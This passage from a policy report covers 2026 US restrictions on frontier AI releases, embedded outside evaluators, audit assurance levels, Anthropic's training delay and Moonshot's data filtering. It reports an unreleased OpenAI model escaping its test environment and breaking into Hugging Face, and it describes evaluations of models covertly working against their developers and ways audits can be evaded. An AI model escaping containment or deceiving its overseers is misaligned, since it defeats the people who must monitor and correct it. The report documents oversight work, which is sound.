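The Amazon finding would score low on the first question because, according to Anthropic's evidence, weaker models could do the same. OpenAI had no such scale for GPT-2.

### The executive order and GPT-5.6

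President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, ten days before the export controls. It directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, specifies that this period comes before release to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days.

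An earlier draft reportedly included a request for up to 90 days. The White House pulled it on May 21 after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

A classified test of cyberattack ability determines which models the scheme covers. The order set no threshold and gave the agencies until August 1 to work out the details. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order rules out using its provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

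OpenAI came under pressure next, when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request to an American AI company before a launch. On June 26, OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models to around 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*.

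OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's case. But Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company also objected to making such a process the default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

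### A licensing system in practice

Adam Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026), building on his August article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No single step amounts to a licence, but OpenAI had good reason to agree to the request it received, which came two weeks after Commerce had shut down a competitor's newest products.

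The two articles share an author, and the Center for American Progress is a critic of the administration, but writers with other outlooks reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would amount to involuntary preapproval, and said in late June that events had confirmed this. The strongest evidence against the description is the text of the order, which lets a company decline. However, the export controls were compulsory, and a company deciding whether to decline now has to consider them.

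The government finished its framework by August 1 but has not published it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text and related records, then sued for them on September 1. On October 30 the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of what it withheld:

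| Records withheld | What the index reveals |
|---|---|
| Framework for covered models | Seven pages, dated July 31 |
| Draft executive order | Seven pages, cited as the record on the government's legal authority |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories | Names of trusted partners cleared for early access, dated June 25 to September 17 |

The government argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and that the partner lists come from companies' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

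The framework's requirements, the companies taking part and the models it covers are therefore still unknown. Conner also asks who has access to the framework and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect outside testing, because Anthropic had used the UK's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

Secrecy also makes the rules harder to challenge. State Farm could challenge the 1981 rescission of the car safety rule because there was a statute and a public record of the agency's reasons. A developer or customer who thinks the government has blocked a model arbitrarily has no published standard to compare the decision with.

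### What had changed since 2019

GPT-2 and Mythos Preview are the two best-known cases of a developer withholding a finished model as too dangerous. Their differences help explain why restriction attracted more support the second time. The last column assigns these differences to levels of the multi-level perspective, which is an interpretation not found in the works cited here.

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Anthropic and OpenAI models, 2026 | Level in the theory |
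|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Convincing text, but no working scheme for misuse | Thousands of serious flaws in software in daily use | Landscape, with a cause inside the industry |
| Partners | Four institutions that studied the model | About 200 organisations, many able to repair their own software | Niche |
| Competitors' conduct | Others soon published comparable models | OpenAI also restricted a cybersecurity model | Regime |
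| Government backing | No rule or request behind the delay | Executive order, export controls and direct requests | Regime |

Some of these flaws had been in the world's software for decades, and no AI company could change that quickly, so they are part of the landscape. But the shock came when AI models that the industry itself had built began finding the flaws in large numbers. The case only partly fits the theory, which usually treats landscape pressure as coming from outside an industry.

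The partners made the largest practical difference between the 2019 and 2026 delays. Software makers could use the 2026 delay to repair their products as well as to study the risks, while nobody could patch the public's exposure to fake text in 2019. The free credits also served as shielding, as mail subsidies did for early steamships. Anthropic planned to charge partners for the model once the credits ran out, so it could restrict the release without giving up all revenue from it.

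About a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its competitor OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber with tiered access. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones. This happened before the executive order, so government pressure cannot fully explain the restrictions. But OpenAI planned an open launch for its main product, GPT-5.6, until the government intervened. Companies seem more willing to restrict a specialised security tool voluntarily than to hold back the model most of their customers are waiting for.

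Geels and Schot include officials in the regime, and an order that binds a company changes the regime's rules. The rivalry with China that shaped the executive order is part of the landscape. In 2026, that rivalry gave the government a reason to keep powerful models from foreigners but also a reason to shorten the review.

### Objections and replies

Restricted release can favour large firms. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework, which it had shown to selected companies but generally not to smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports the coalition's argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains. A large company can also survive weeks of delay more easily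 than a small one whose only product is waiting for approval. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, raises the related danger of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the process so that few models are approved.

Anthropic has partly addressed this problem in its own programme. The June extension included non-profits that maintain software used by many other organisations. On October 6, Anthropic moved to three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for, with Glasswing's existing members in a tier called Specialized Access. An application process is fairer than an invitation, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies. These changes don't help small developers who want to sell their own models and cannot read the government's rules.

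A more serious worry is that officials could use the power to approve releases to reward and punish. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic since at least February, when the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow uses such as mass surveillance. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that this quarrel, more than fear of the model, explains the June order, though the later request to OpenAI is some evidence that security concerns were real. Conner gives a hypothetical case in which officials let one political party use a new model before an election but not the other. The public might never know, because the lists of trusted partners are secret.

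Most of these critics think the government should have some power over releases. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and allow judicial review. Anthropic said on the day of the withdrawal that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute. A law could settle the main disagreements, which are over who writes the rules and who can appeal.

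The hardest objection to answer is that restriction stops working once anyone can download an equivalent model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, though export controls can still work at certain chokepoints. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow legal path to regulating open-weight models. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), Protect Democracy's account of its lawsuit, describes the framework as applying to models whose code is not public. If so, the framework leaves out the models that are hardest to recall. The consultancy RANE makes the commercial version of the objection in *From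 Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), warning that limits on American models could help Chinese rivals win foreign customers.

Anthropic replies that a head start is enough. In June it expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Repairs made before then will still protect people after attackers get a comparable model. OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 had no lasting benefit of this kind. But whether the head start is enough depends on how many flaws the partners repair before it ends, and Anthropic itself reports that repair is the bottleneck. The number of repairs installed would be a better measure of the programme than the number of flaws found.

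### How far restricted release has spread

The Information wrote in June of a "new normal" for companies about to release leading models. Later evidence supports this for Anthropic and OpenAI. The latest of the withheld messages about trusted partners is dated September 17, more than two months after the government cleared GPT-5.6, so officials were apparently still approving early users for other releases. In October, Anthropic still limited its most advanced security features to professionals it had verified.

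It is much less certain whether developers other than Anthropic and OpenAI will restrict their releases. The government has not named the laboratories that received its messages, so Google, Meta or xAI may be among them. Google and Microsoft took part in Glasswing as users of Anthropic's model, which does not commit them to staging releases of their own. The public accounts of restricted launches in 2026 cited here cover only Anthropic and OpenAI, so they do not show whether any Chinese developer limits a model to vetted users first. The American framework would not apply to a Chinese company's launches in China, and a Chinese developer that publishes its weights cannot add an approval process afterwards.

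## Outside assessors and delayed training, 2026

In the last months of 2026, a few developers tried safety practices that most of the industry had not adopted. Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic also delayed training its next model, and the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from a model's training data. Nobody yet knows which of these practices will spread, so the criteria for success can be set in advance.

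### From testing models to auditing companies

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models to test. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists the subjects they covered for GPT-5, including deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. Such testers learn about a model but little about the company. METR, which has tested models for several developers, said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

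METR got closer to an audit in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. The companies also approved what METR could disclose from that information.

In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more demanding system. Auditors would examine the whole company, using deep access to confidential information to check its safety and security claims. A correct audit of a single model can still mislead, because the company may keep a riskier version for internal use, change the model's filters a week after the audit, or run a secure public service while leaving the weights poorly protected. The paper defines four levels of assurance, based on how much an audit could rule out.

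| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; the model through an API, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | Months; some of the model's inner workings, training logs, decision records and staff interviews | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
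| High | Several years; full access, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
| Very high | Continuous; also unannounced inspections and checks built into the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

Brundage and his co-authors recommend limited assurance for all frontier developers, and moderate assurance soon for the most advanced. They very roughly estimate that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one $1 million or more. The two higher levels are not yet feasible. High assurance would also require someone other than the audited company to pay.

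The paper was co-written by staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the organisations that later made agreements with developers. They know the work well, but they stand to benefit if there is more of it.

### Two ways to let assessors in

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

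Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers an explanation for this kind of imitation. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Companies without the practice would then lose scarce staff, a private sanction that was absent in the car and energy cases. However, the evidence is one executive's recollection, and OpenAI had another reason to act that September, because its model had recently broken into Hugging Face.

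Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR access to its internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes agreements covering four organisations.

| Assessor and company | Access | Scope | Control over publication |
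|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access to internal tools and systems | The company's risks and how it assesses them | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions and delays; it must formally confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
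| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model saved during training, samples of its behaviour and monitoring records | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected internal tests | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
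| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings |

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower than Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI let them in voluntarily, but considers the arrangement a retreat from the September promise. The arrangement looks like what Smith called translation, since OpenAI adopted the practice but kept control of what assessors see.

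OpenAI did give some assessors ways to object. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise says that Apollo's right to describe the limits on its work is an essential part of the agreement.

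Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators, such as the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. On the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*, METR's work at Anthropic probably comes closest to moderate assurance, while Transluce's six weeks of work are nearer to limited assurance. High assurance would require giving an assessor the authority to examine any decision it chooses, which neither company has done.

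### What METR could publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks.

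In August, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic said in its public report that the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than twofold. The company was less certain in the confidential version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. Using figures from the confidential version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but readers could not have known from it how close the estimate was to two, and METR could tell them only because it had seen both versions.

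The same assessment shows that a company can withhold important evidence even without a veto. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is both a safety reason and a commercial one, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. METR did list the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know that some evidence is missing.

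OpenAI's assessors had much less time to produce results by early December. Transluce's access was due to begin only that month, and Apollo's four months run into 2027.

### Who pays, and who is independent

Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what assessors should see.

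One of those investments, spread evenly, would come to $200 million a year, enough for 200 moderate-assurance audits at $1 million each. That is far more than the handful of frontier developers could use. The main drawback for a developer is the risk to its secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. It also works inside two competing companies, which lets it compare them but may make each worry about what the other could learn.

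*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Mowshowitz describes Goodfire's assessment as resembling contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

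METR's willingness to correct Anthropic's public account is some evidence that it is not too close to the company, but it still lacks authority. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a government that can punish the bank. Nuclear inspectors had the backing of an insurer and a federal regulator, whereas METR can only publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the practice may amount to little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Giving assessors more access would not give their findings more influence.

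### Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and weight security. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

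The announcement came nine months after Anthropic gave up its pause pledge. The company chose the timing and length of the delay itself and made no promise about later models, so the delay did not restore the pledge. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but he called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

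The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect a day later. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, its model predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or half a day or less for each week of delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop research. Its staff can keep improving their methods and existing models, and the run that starts in January can probably use what they learn.

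But Anthropic said it paused pretraining to improve security and alignment, which a forecast of capabilities does not measure. Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Whether the six weeks were worthwhile depends on what standard Anthropic set and whether it meets that standard in January. METR's staff inside the company may be able to check this, if their access extends to the decision.

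### A wait before using new models for research

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, to slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect than the training delay. He estimates that if Anthropic kept waiting as AI took over more research, full automation of AI research would come a median of about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

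A two-week wait can cause a four-week delay because it applies again to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry and hopes that pacing could provide "an extra year or two". On these estimates, waits of that length would fall well short of that. Both sets of estimates rely on the same model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

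Anthropic's third step was to pause the general release of new frontier models until the company itself decides that its filters against misuse have improved enough. The pause extends the restricted releases from earlier in the year, and it may cost Anthropic more than the other two steps because it postpones sales.

### How competitors responded

OpenAI had slowed down first, pausing frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic's delay was new mainly because no incident had prompted it.

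Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better, which usually indicates that it is more capable. Developers would commit not to go below an agreed perplexity score until they met a specific milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

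Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider the idea good but weaker than other proposals, partly because developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse but still be extremely capable. Pachocki also acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't measure progress made after pretraining.

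OpenAI would not have to do anything under a common limit until others agreed to it. In the threshold model, that puts OpenAI among the firms that act only if others do, while Anthropic acted alone but took only a small step. No competitor is known to have announced a matching delay by December 5.

### Moonshot filters its training data

Since users of an open-weight model can switch off its filters, its developer may prefer to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the data for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. In 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the approach on language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models on data without text about biological threats, and the models remained poor at the subject even after a lot of further training on it. But the models could still use dangerous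 information that someone supplied in a prompt. OpenAI also filtered the data for its open-weight gpt-oss models that year.

Moonshot applied the idea to cyberattacks in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Removing material about cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test but did not eliminate the skill. Such a filter can probably only reduce the skill partly, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, which a developer would want to keep.

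Although its result was limited, the practice was more than symbolic, since the model lost some ability that customers may have wanted. Filtering fits how developers already work, because they routinely sort and clean their data. Moonshot may have taken the method from the earlier American and British work or developed it independently. Either way, this is a rare case of a leading Chinese developer adopting a voluntary safeguard against severe misuse.

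### Signs to watch for in 2027

Outside assessment meets more of the six conditions for diffusion than the other practices do. The judgements in the table are this report's own, as is the choice of events that would show whether a practice is spreading.

| Practice | Conditions present | Conditions missing | Sign of spread by December 2027 | Sign of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors inside the company | Early funding; a broad coalition; a shock (the Hugging Face break-in) when a proposal was ready | A general legal duty to give such access; penalties from insurers or customers | Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI publishes terms as strong as METR's at Anthropic | OpenAI's broader assessment with Transluce, planned for early 2027, does not happen |
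| Delayed training | Early support from Anthropic's leadership; a shock at OpenAI | Measurable benefit; binding rules; penalties | A competitor delays a large run without an incident of its own | Anthropic starts in January without explaining what improved |
| Pause in general release | A shock (the software flaws found by Mythos); some government backing | Public rules that bind everyone, including open-weight developers | Another developer holds back its main model until it meets a published test | Anthropic resumes without evidence of better filters |
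| 14-day wait | Early support from Anthropic; assessors could check the dates | Broad coalition; binding rules; penalties | Another developer adopts a wait, or a legislature requires one | Anthropic ends the experiment or exempts an important model |
| Filtered training data | Measurable effect on test scores; early research | Binding rules; penalties; a broad coalition | DeepSeek or Alibaba publishes scores with and without a filter | Moonshot drops the filter, or users cheaply restore the missing skills |

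Governments could create some of the missing conditions for audits without requiring everyone to have one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments settle whether ordinary insurance covers harm from AI, and require frontier developers that sell to the state to have insurance that explicitly covers it. An insurer that had to pay for an accident would then have its own reason to ask for an audit. They also suggest making audits a condition of public contracts, with stricter requirements in defence and health.
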